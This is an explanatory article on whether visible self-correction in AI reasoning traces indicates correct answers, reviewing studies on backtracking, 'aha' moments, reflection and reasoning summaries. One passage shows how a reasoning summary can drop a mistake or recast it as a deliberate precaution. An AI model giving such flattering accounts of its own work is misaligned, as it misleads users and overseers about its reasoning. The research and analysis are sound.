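# Does visible self-correction in AI reasoning earn users' trust or only attract it?

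## What is visible self-correction, and what would it mean for it to earn trust?

Visible self-correction is any passage shown to a user in which an AI model expresses doubt about, checks, withdraws or revises something it has just written. It appears mostly in the output of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Phrases like "wait" and "let me check" are common in this working, and some readers take them as a sign of care. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people what they had found helpful in a model's displayed reasoning, and some named self-correction as a kind of quality control.

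An invented example shows what such a passage looks like. Someone asks a model what a $50 jacket costs after a shop cuts the price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. The model writes:

> The price goes down 20% and then up 20%, so the two changes cancel and the jacket costs $50 again. Wait, that's wrong. The second 20% applies to the lower price. Taking 20% off $50 leaves $40, and 20% of $40 is $8, so the jacket costs $48. Let me double-check: 50 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 48. Yes.

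Then it answers: $48.

The quoted passage is a reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer. The developer's blog post *What Is Reasoning* explains that a trace is ordinary text that the model has learned to put in a separate place.

"Wait, that's wrong" begins a stretch of backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning, returns to an earlier point and tries a different approach. Reflection is a broader term for any text in which a model re-examines its work. It is corrective when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, as when $50 became $48 here, and confirmatory when it leaves the answer unchanged, like the multiplication at the end of the trace. A person skimming the text may not notice the difference between the two kinds.

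Researchers define self-correction differently, so any figure on how often models correct themselves depends on the definition used. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find the best explanation for a set of facts, treats "backtracking" and "self-correction" as the same thing. It uses a model to label the traces, with instructions to count admissions of error, deliberate restarts and changes of strategy. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses a model to label traces, but instructs it not to mistake minor arithmetic errors, rephrasing or added detail for backtracking. Under both definitions, the "Wait" in the jacket trace should count, but the final double-check should not, since it changes nothing. A user could still easily see the double-check as the model correcting itself.

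### What users see in late 2026

People who use the leading products never see most of this text, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace. They offer a reasoning summary instead, which is a shorter account of the trace, usually written by a model, and even that is often off by default.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models return an empty reasoning field. Developers can switch on a summary, which a different model writes. Claude may refuse if asked to put its reasoning in the answer instead.

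OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which used GPT-5.5 as its example in mid-2026, describes a similar arrangement, in which developers cannot get the raw reasoning and receive a summary only if they request one. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, documents the same summary option alongside an example that uses the newer GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series, describes "thought summaries" that developers can enable.

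OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The summary is written in the first person and describes looking at a straightforward question, considering whether to add a hint of Parisian charm, and deciding to be brief. So a summary can sound like someone thinking aloud even though it is a later account of the trace.

All of these are settings for developers. The maker of an app can show the summary, hide it behind a button or discard it, and can change that choice later. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that their summaries had disappeared. In the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, one user then gave the same coin-weighing puzzle to the same model through OpenAI's paid developer service and through Codex. The developer service returned whole paragraphs. Codex returned only headings such as "Analyzing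 second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", which are too short to show a correction even if the trace contained one.

Users can still see the raw traces of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that other people can run the models. The best known is DeepSeek-R1. Its developers reported an "aha moment" while training a separate model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, when it began to write "wait" much more often. Much of the research on self-correction therefore relies on text that users of closed products do not see.

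### What a summary can do to a correction

The jacket trace could be summarized in one line as "The price falls to $40 and then rises by 20% to $48." That is accurate, but it leaves out the mistake. Another summary might be "I made sure to apply the increase to the reduced price," which presents the mistake as a precaution. Only someone who reads the trace itself would know that the model first made the obvious mistake.

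*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a user study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), includes a real example in an appendix. DeepSeek-R1 uses a symmetry property to solve an integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Partway through, it writes "But wait", checks whether the property always holds by deriving it from scratch, and confirms that it does. At the end it writes "But wait" again, this time about how to format the letter of its multiple-choice answer. The summary of this reasoning leaves out both passages and just states the property, applies it and gives the result.

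Palod and colleagues made that summary themselves, using GPT-4o-mini and an instruction to stay under 250 words, so we can't use it to estimate how often the commercial summarisers drop a correction. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but it is unclear whether a withdrawn mistake counts as a key idea. When OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning in early 2025, it told TechRadar, for *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that the model reviews the raw trace, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. It also said that, according to users, understanding how the model reasons "helps build trust in its answers".

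### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who feels reassured when they see a model correct itself may be assuming that the correction affected the answer, that it improved the answer, or that an answer with a correction in it is more likely to be right. One of these assumptions can be true while another is false.

In the jacket trace, the correction changed a wrong answer to the right one. If the model had instead worked out $48 first and then written, "Wait, down 20% and up 20% cancel, so it must be $50," it would have used the same phrase and seemed just as careful, but it would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one. In the integral, neither "But wait" passage changed the answer.

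It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether a correction affected the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a trace build on earlier ones, and finds that wrong steps seldom affect the final answer. In a manual check of errors that no later step had used, 40% had dropped out because the model tried a different strategy, and another 33% because it explicitly went back and corrected the step. Other errors were never corrected, but the rest of the trace ignored them and the answer was unharmed. Because an uncorrected error can be harmless, a right answer after a correction doesn't prove that the correction was needed.

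Whether a correction *predicts* a right answer is a question about frequencies, and it needs some arithmetic. Take a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 of them right. Corrections appear in 15% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a correction | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Without a correction | 680 | 140 | 83% |

An answer with a correction in it is less likely to be right than one without. A correction's diagnostic value is how much seeing it should change a reader's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Before the reader looks at the trace, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Corrections are half as common in right answers as in wrong ones, so seeing one halves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

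Corrections can help even if the model does worse on the problems where they appear. Suppose the 180 problems that drew a correction were harder than the rest, and the model would have solved only 50% of them, or 90, without correcting itself. It solved 120, so the corrections added 30 right answers and raised its overall score from 77% to 80%. They are still a warning sign, because they cluster on hard problems. Similarly, people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, but the medicine isn't the cause.

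How a reader should interpret a correction also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose that 100 of the 820 answers without a correction were to problems just as hard, and that the model got 50 of those right. Among hard problems, then, 67% of answers with a correction would be right, compared with 50% of those without one. A reader who can recognise a hard problem should therefore find a correction encouraging, while one who can't should find it worrying, and both would be reasoning correctly from what they know.

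If the two rates were swapped, so that corrections appeared in 30% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, an answer with a correction would be right 89% of the time. Corrections could be this useful as a sign of a right answer even if every one were a decorative step, meaning a written step with almost no causal effect on the final answer. For example, the model might habitually add "let me check" when the problem is easy and there is no error to find.

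### Earned and attracted trust

A display can make people trust a model more without making them better at knowing when to trust it. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to measure both the rate at which people accept right answers (H) and the rate at which they accept wrong ones (F). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses these two rates, under their traditional names "hit rate" and "false alarm rate", to describe how people respond to AI advice.

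The names come from signal detection theory, a framework for judgments based on noisy evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives examples ranging from spotting a faint stimulus to deciding whether a defendant is guilty. In each case, a person's accuracy depends on how well they can tell the two situations apart and how much evidence they demand before saying yes.

Applied to AI answers, the theory assumes that every answer leaves the reader with an impression of how convincing it is. Right answers are more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two overlap a lot. In its simplest form, the theory treats these impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The reader accepts any answer that is convincing enough to meet some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and response bias is the position of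 the threshold.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to work them out. The tool is the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard methods. The two formulas needed here are:

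- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

If d′ is zero, the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and a higher value means better discrimination. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. In an extreme example from OpenWetWare, a wiki for biology laboratories, a person who says "true" on practically every trial, with H and F both at 101/102, has a c of −2.3 and a d′ of zero.

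A display earns trust if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It attracts trust if it raises acceptance of both. In the following invented figures, readers first see answers alone and then see them with one of two displays:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Display that earns trust | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| Display that attracts trust | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |

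Both displays raise acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, so a researcher who tested only right answers would find them equally good. They differ on wrong answers: readers catch more errors than before with one display and accept more with the other. A real display can have both effects, making readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones but also more willing to accept answers in general.

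Counting correct decisions is a poor substitute for these measures, because the count depends on how often the model is right. If half of the model's answers are right, readers of the trust-attracting display judge 59% of answers correctly, slightly fewer than the 60% they manage with no display. If the model is right 80% of the time, the same readers judge 69% correctly without changing their behavior. Their score rises only because they tend to accept answers and more of the answers are right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%, higher than readers of the trust-earning display, but would catch no errors. This is one reason Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones when they tested whether seeing a trace helps people spot mistakes.

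Suppose the model is again right 80% of the time, and a reader with nothing else to go on accepts only the answers that contain a correction. By the same measures, this reader has an H of 15%, an F of 30% and a d′ of −0.51, which is worse than guessing. A reader who rejects only those answers has an H of 85%, an F of 70% and a d′ of +0.51. But two out of three corrected answers are still right, so it makes more sense to check them first than to throw them away.

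## Are answers that show self-correction more often right?

In most of the models that researchers have measured, answers that show self-correction are wrong more often than answers that don't. Much of this gap exists because hard problems produce both more corrections and more errors. The gap shrinks when researchers compare attempts at the same problem, but on math it doesn't disappear.

### A million traces

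d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collected just over a million traces from three small open-weight models: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and paused every 50 steps to test it. At each of these checkpoints the model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random its output is. The smallest model faced 500 math problems from a benchmark called MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a trapped car. The two larger models did only the math.

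They counted "reasoning shifts", a narrower category than visible self-correction. A trace qualified only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, confirmed that the model then revised its plan by dropping an answer, changing its method or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases counted as no shift, and so would a double-check like the one in the jacket trace. GPT-4o matched the majority view of human volunteers on 18 of 20 test traces. Any two volunteers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so even careful readers have trouble telling whether a model has revised its plan.

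Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were right 2.57% of the time after a shift and 16.44% of the time otherwise.

That gap mixes three very different tasks. The model almost never solved a Rush Hour board, and it shifted on 14% of its attempts at that puzzle. Rush Hour supplies about 83% of the shifts and practically none of the right answers, by the paper's counts. The 2.57% therefore mostly reflects how bad the model is at Rush Hour.

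On math alone, 14.4% of answers with a shift were right, compared with 32.7% of those without. On crosswords, answers with a shift were right more often, at 20.1% compared with 9.6%. Some of this apparent benefit may come from copying. The model's instructions included a worked example, for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", in which the solver tries a wrong reading and then corrects it to reach INSOLE. The same clue was in the test, and in a trace that the paper reprints, the model reproduces the correction from its instructions almost word for word.

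### The same problem, tried again

Because the models attempted each problem many times, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro could compare attempts with and without a shift at the same problem. They used a regression that gives each problem its own baseline, so that a hard problem counts against neither group. The last column shows what is left of the gap on math:

| | Right with a shift | Right without | Raw gap | Gap on the same problem |
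|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.4% | 32.7% | 18 points | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.2% | 66.1% | 38 points | 8 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 45.7% | 18 points | 5 points |

Difficulty accounts for more than half of the gap in the smallest model and more than three-quarters of it in the 7-billion-parameter model. On crosswords, the same method left shifts with an advantage of about 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

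The researchers also had the models try the same problems again with a prompt to reconsider. At temperature zero, the 7-billion-parameter model got 67% of its second answers right when its first trace had contained no shift, but only 26% when the first trace had contained one. This is again what one would expect if the problems themselves were mostly to blame for the wrong answers.

In the math data, a shift is a much weaker sign of a wrong answer once the reader knows the problem, but it is still a mildly bad sign. This differs from the invented example of the 1,000 questions, where a correction became a good sign once the reader knew that a problem was hard.

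A model may change course because its attempt has already gone wrong, and such an attempt is likely to end in a wrong answer whatever the model does next. The difference of 5 to 8 points therefore doesn't show that shifts make these models less accurate. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for whether an attempt had already gone wrong before the shift.

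For a reader judging a single answer, the raw gap in accuracy is the relevant one, and it is large in the 7-billion-parameter model. About two in seven answers with a shift were right, compared with about two in three without one. But only about 3% of that model's wrong math answers contained a shift, so a reader who checked only answers with a shift would miss the other 97%.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested two better-known models on MATH-500. GPT-4o got 34% of its answers right with a shift and 66% without, and DeepSeek-R1 got 20% and 54%. The DeepSeek figures need some caution. The paper's main text says that R1 shifted in at most 0.25% of its traces, while the tables put it at around 5%. The math prompt also told models to stay within 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and R1 normally writes thousands. A model that starts again under such a tight limit may simply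 run out of room.

### How rare is an "aha" moment?

A single trace that changes course and ends well could just be lucky. To count as a real "aha" moment in this study, a change of course had to meet three conditions, which apply to one problem at one checkpoint in training:

- **Prior failures:** at every earlier checkpoint, the model got the problem right less often than some threshold δ₁.
- **Prior stability:** at every earlier checkpoint, it shifted on the problem less often than a threshold δ₂.
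- **Performance gain:** at this checkpoint, attempts with a shift are right more often than attempts in general, by more than a threshold δ₃. In symbols, P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ₃.

On their conference poster, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that 0.45% to 2.80% of the smallest model's problem-checkpoint pairs met these conditions at the highest temperature, depending on how strict the first two thresholds were. For the third threshold, they accepted any gain.

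Even those percentages may be too high, because eight attempts are too few to establish a gain. One problem in the paper is to find the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d, where a, b, c and d are positive and add up to 1. In one attempt out of eight, the model dropped its first approach because it was leading to infinity, switched to a standard inequality and reached the right answer, 64. The other seven attempts didn't shift and were wrong. The shift therefore has a measured success rate of 100% and a gain of 87.5 points, based on a single attempt.

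In another example, the model calculates that an angle in a hexagon is −40°, notes that the angle should be positive, and answers 40°. This passed the test because it happened to be right, but simply dropping the minus sign showed little insight.

### Reconsideration on demand

Prompting a model to reconsider can still improve its accuracy, even if a spontaneous change of course is a sign that the answer is wrong. In the second run, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." to the prompt. The smallest model's accuracy on math rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

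The paper's introduction presents the 8.41-point gain as the result of triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain, but that figure covers all 320,000 math attempts in the comparison, not just the uncertain ones. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words instead of strongly favouring one. In a larger set of 464,000 math attempts, accuracy on the most uncertain fifth rose from 19.7% to 35.1%, a gain of 15.4 points, while the rest gained 5.8 points.

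Part of that difference is probably luck. An unusually uncertain attempt tends to be a bad one, so a fresh attempt at the same problem would go better on average even without a "wait". But the less uncertain attempts improved too, which luck can't explain. Every sentence the researchers tried expressed doubt, so we can't tell whether the doubt helped or whether any prompt to keep working would have done as well.

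The gain also depended on the model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 6 points on a subset of the math problems, while the Llama model lost 4. On crosswords, the smallest model gained less than half a point.

Spontaneous shifts didn't become helpful when the model was uncertain. Among the smallest model's most uncertain math attempts, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without, although this gap was no longer distinguishable from zero once the regression controlled for the problem. The raw gap among its other attempts was 23 points, so a shift was a weaker sign of a wrong answer when the model was already uncertain.

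These results are compatible because the researchers added their "wait" sentence to good and bad attempts alike, whereas spontaneous shifts tend to occur in attempts that are going badly.

### Counting backtracks

In models built for long reasoning, almost every trace contains something that looks like a correction, so it makes more sense to ask how many there are. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, ran four such models 20 times each on 90 competition math problems and 198 difficult science questions. The largest was a 670-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. As a measure of backtracking, they counted ten words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "going back". These are the average counts per trace:

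| | Math, right | Math, wrong | Science, right | Science, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron, 49 billion | 106 | 269 | 89 | 107 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 95 | 352 | 92 | 173 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 182 | 269 | 152 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670 billion | 188 | 323 | 122 | 237 |

Wrong answers had more backtracks in every case. The words counted as backtracks include "but" and "however", which appear in plenty of sentences that correct nothing, so these numbers are closer to a count of hesitations and contrasts than of corrections.

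Wrong traces are also longer, so any given word is likely to appear in them more often. Hassid and colleagues therefore grouped the traces by length and compared right and wrong ones within each group. In almost all cases, the right ones still had fewer backtracks. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the four models, on math. Its right answers had slightly more backtracking keywords per token (one every 92 tokens) than its wrong ones (one every 102), so the higher count in its wrong math answers comes entirely from their length.

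Sorting by length only partly controls for difficulty, and the backtrack counts mix easy and hard questions. The study's length comparison controls for difficulty better, because it uses 20 attempts at the same question. On math, the longest attempts were still right less often than the shortest. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 83% of its shortest attempts and 59% of its longest, and the Nemotron model in 63% and 29%.

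Length is a much less reliable sign when comparing answers to different questions. Hassid and colleagues split the math problems into three groups by how often each model solved them. The Nemotron model's right answers to the hardest third were longer on average (12,400 tokens) than its wrong answers to the easiest third (11,100), so a reader who trusted shorter answers would favor the wrong ones.

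*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reached similar conclusions with ten reasoning models on math and science. Longer traces and more time spent reviewing earlier steps were both associated with lower accuracy. The best predictor of accuracy was the share of steps in branches the model later abandoned. This is close to what a reader would call backtracking, but it measures how much work was wasted rather than how often the model wrote "wait".

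### What a "wait" is evidence of

A correction suggests that the model made a mistake, which is a bad sign for the answer, but also that the model detected it, which is a good sign. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) isolated the first part with an experiment on OLMo-3, a fully open model. They took the opening steps of a correct solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error added, and had the model continue from each version. Then they checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

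After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of openings with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before that training, the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%. Training raised d′, the signal-detection measure used earlier for readers, from 0.77 to 1.29. So the model did write "wait" more often after real errors, and training made the word a better indicator of them, though it also made the model slightly more likely to write it when there was no error.

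But if errors are rare, even the trained model's "wait" usually follows a correct step. If one step in ten contained a mistake, a "wait" at that model's rates would raise the chance that the preceding step was wrong from 10% to only 24%. The experiment also used only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a misread question or a bad choice of method.

Other work confirms that "wait" has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) located the point in a trace where the probability of the right answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to open a reconsideration, and after the jump it tends to start a re-check of something already settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also found words like this before and after models had settled on an answer.

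The evidence on hesitant wording is mixed. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found more phrases like "I think", "I realize" and "might" in the reasoning behind wrong answers when models classified classroom talk. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) ran a stricter test, using regressions to compare traces of similar length from the same model on the same item. Hedging was denser in wrong attempts on one of its two tasks, with no clear difference on the other. The density of self-corrections had no statistically significant link with wrong answers on either task, although both estimates pointed toward more self-correction in wrong attempts.

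That null result and the 5-to-8-point gap in the math data are compatible because the studies measured different things. One measured how densely a trace was packed with corrections, after allowing for length, and the other whether a trace contained a substantial change of plan. A real change of plan seems to be a worse sign than a few scattered "waits". d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro saw the same pattern in their own data. When they ignored the judge and counted any trace with a cue phrase, the smallest model's raw gap on math at the highest temperature fell from 14 points to 4.

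People who use closed products mostly see the answer rather than the trace, so hedging in the answer may matter more to them. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones, but three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing, and 1 would be perfect.

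### Length, and larger models

Output length separates right from wrong answers better than hedging does, at least on some benchmarks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on MATH-500 and found that length alone did this with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93. Length worked best for Gemma-3-27B, a model with no special training in reasoning, and on average it worked no better for reasoning models than for the others. Long outputs are evidently a sign of wrong answers even in models that weren't trained to deliberate at length. However, length also transferred between benchmarks less well than the other signals. In all eight models, it lost accuracy when the researchers calibrated it on one benchmark and used it on another.

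*U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on each of four benchmarks. The two groups overlapped so much that length was a poor indicator of whether any single answer was right.

Longer reasoning can also go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) had models read documents and work out what causes what. Most did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on its shortest quarter of traces and 0.58 on its longest quarter, on a scale that penalises both missed and invented causal links. The correlations were weak, and statistically significant for only two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1. Still, on a task that rewards thoroughness, a long trace may be a sign that the model read the documents carefully.

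There is much less evidence on the strongest current models, because outsiders don't have the raw traces they would need to repeat these counts. Even among models with open traces, some write "wait" much more often than others. Kou and colleagues found that on MATH-500, QwQ-32B wrote it 4.4 times per thousand tokens and the newer Qwen3.8-27B only 0.9 times. The same number of "waits" can therefore be ordinary for one model and unusual for another.

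Even if corrections are just as bad a sign in stronger models, readers should react less strongly to them. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the odds that an answer is right are about five times lower when it contains a shift. If the same were true of a model that gets 95% of a user's questions right, its answers with a shift would still be right about 80% of the time.

### Evidence on the other side

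Models that answer questions about images show no clear penalty for self-correction. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied five such models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and used a GPT-4o model to flag answers that contained backtracking or verification. The weakest model got 28.1% of its flagged answers right, compared with 31.0% overall on a set of geometry questions, using the same methods of choosing an answer. For the strongest model, the corresponding figures were 65.5% and 61.9%. The differences for the other three models ranged from roughly zero to 5 percentage points, mostly in favour of the flagged answers.

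Wu and colleagues conclude that "aha moments" don't improve accuracy, and these figures are weak evidence against that conclusion. The paper reports each model's flagged accuracy only for the method that made it highest, which makes the flagged answers look better. It also doesn't specify that the flagged figures come from the geometry questions, so the figures being compared may cover different questions. Because the flag covers verification as well as backtracking, it would include answers that were already right and that the model merely checked. The paper doesn't compare attempts at the same problem.

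The clearest result in favour of revision comes from a model that reasons without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Its design lets researchers see, after each pass, which answer it would give if it stopped there. Cui and Ye did this for 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions, shuffling the four options 25 times.

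Cui and Ye counted a run as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". Backtracking occurred in 32% of runs, and those runs were "34%" more accurate than the rest.

The reported 34% advantage could be in percentage points or relative, but another figure from the same study helps settle which. Runs with backtracking ended on the right answer 52% of the time. If the gap were 34 points, the other runs would be right only 18% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the gap is relative, they would be right about 39% of the time, which is more plausible, and the advantage would be about 13 points.

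This model's first guess is often shallow. In 72% of the backtracks, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". Changing such poor first guesses is likely to help, and the runs that never backtrack include many that kept the tempting wrong option. A model whose first answers are usually right would benefit less from backtracking and would be more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

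Question difficulty could be distorting this result too, because Cui and Ye didn't compare runs of the same question that did and didn't backtrack, though their 25 shuffles would have allowed it. The model also writes nothing while it backtracks, so a user would see "echinoderm" and couldn't tell that it had started with "fish".

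## How often does a second look fix a wrong answer?

A second look doesn't often fix a wrong answer, at least once a reasoning model has written that answer down. Most of the trace after a first answer repeats it, whether it is right or wrong. Some wrong answers are corrected, but how many depends heavily on the problem and on whether the model gets new information between attempts.

To measure this, researchers need to know what the model would have answered before its second look.

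### Following an answer through a trace

Reasoning models often state an answer long before they stop reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares these early answers with later ones in ordinary traces. The study used 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five math benchmarks, ranging from the fairly easy MATH-500 to two years of the AIME, a hard American competition for school students.

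A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each trace line by line and marked every line that stated a possible answer, or a value one trivial step away from one. It didn't have to solve the problem or judge the answer. A rule-based program checked each of these candidate answers against the answer key. Finally, the researchers labelled the move from each candidate to the next:

| Candidate | Next candidate | Label |
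|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

"Reflection" in this study means only the text between two successive candidates.

In the real traces, over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, though the token counts in their appendix give a somewhat lower range of about 15% to 41%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points with this additional text.

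### Two percent of what?

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right, so it can be this low even if a model fixes a much larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right on the first try and reflects four times on each problem. If it fixes three of its 20 wrong answers, it has corrected 15% of its mistakes, but only 3 of its 400 reflections, less than 1%, are corrective.

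Based on the study's accuracy figures, reflection fixed a net 7% to 19% of wrong first answers, depending on the model. These percentages are averaged over the five benchmarks and subtract right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

The averages conceal a big difference between easy and hard problems:

| | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong answers repaired (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
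| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 on MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 on AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |

It would make sense for models to catch slips on problems they can solve and miss errors on problems they can't. But the 67% is probably too high. Human annotators checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94%. If the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer, the model's real first answer would look like a correction. A 6% error rate matters a lot on MATH-500, where fewer than 5% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers were wrong.

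Kang and colleagues also tried cutting off reflection by training a small detector to spot Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer and stopping the reasoning there. Average accuracy fell 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to add, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. But the losses on individual benchmarks don't match the table. Accuracy fell by 3 points on MATH-500 and by 4 to 6 on the two AIME sets, where reflection had seemed to add much less. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer. The overall gain from reflection is therefore better established than its split between easy and hard problems.

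The method's main limit is that it can't count corrections made before the first candidate answer. If the jacket trace had read "The two changes cancel. Wait, no they don't," and only then given a price, the study would not have recorded the correction. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 11,800 tokens before its first answer and 3,600 after it, so the study leaves out about three-quarters of the reasoning, including any backtracking there, which may well be more useful than the later corrections. The findings apply to second looks at a finished answer in math, not to backtracking in general.

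### More reflection in training, better first answers

Models trained on reflective text do better, even though reflection fixes so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on traces with different amounts of reflection.

They started from traces that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the original model finish from there. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each, so the most reflective set contained about half as many problems as the least reflective one (3,405 versus 6,754).

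With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later reflection added 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain, but most of the gain still came from better first answers.

A second experiment varied the kind of reflection in the training data. The researchers took 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a real correction and a trace that only confirmed its answer. They trained models on five mixes of the two, with the share of traces containing real corrections ranging from 0% to 100%. The mix made almost no difference. Models trained only on traces with real corrections followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one 4% to 5% of the time, about as often as models trained without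 any.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces expose a model to several routes through the same problem, which helps it choose a good one at the start. Whatever the reason, the same training can make a model more accurate and more visibly self-critical, even if the self-criticism fixes few answers. Someone who prefers a model that double-checks may therefore pick the better model but wrongly credit the double-checking for its accuracy.

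### What a confirming check is worth

A check that leaves an answer unchanged can still be informative if it would sometimes have changed a wrong one. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time on average, and reflection then fixed about 3.5 of the 18.8 wrong answers in every hundred. If reflection left all other answers unchanged, an answer that survived it would be right about 84% of the time, a gain of three points. A check that caught two-thirds of errors would raise the figure to 93%.

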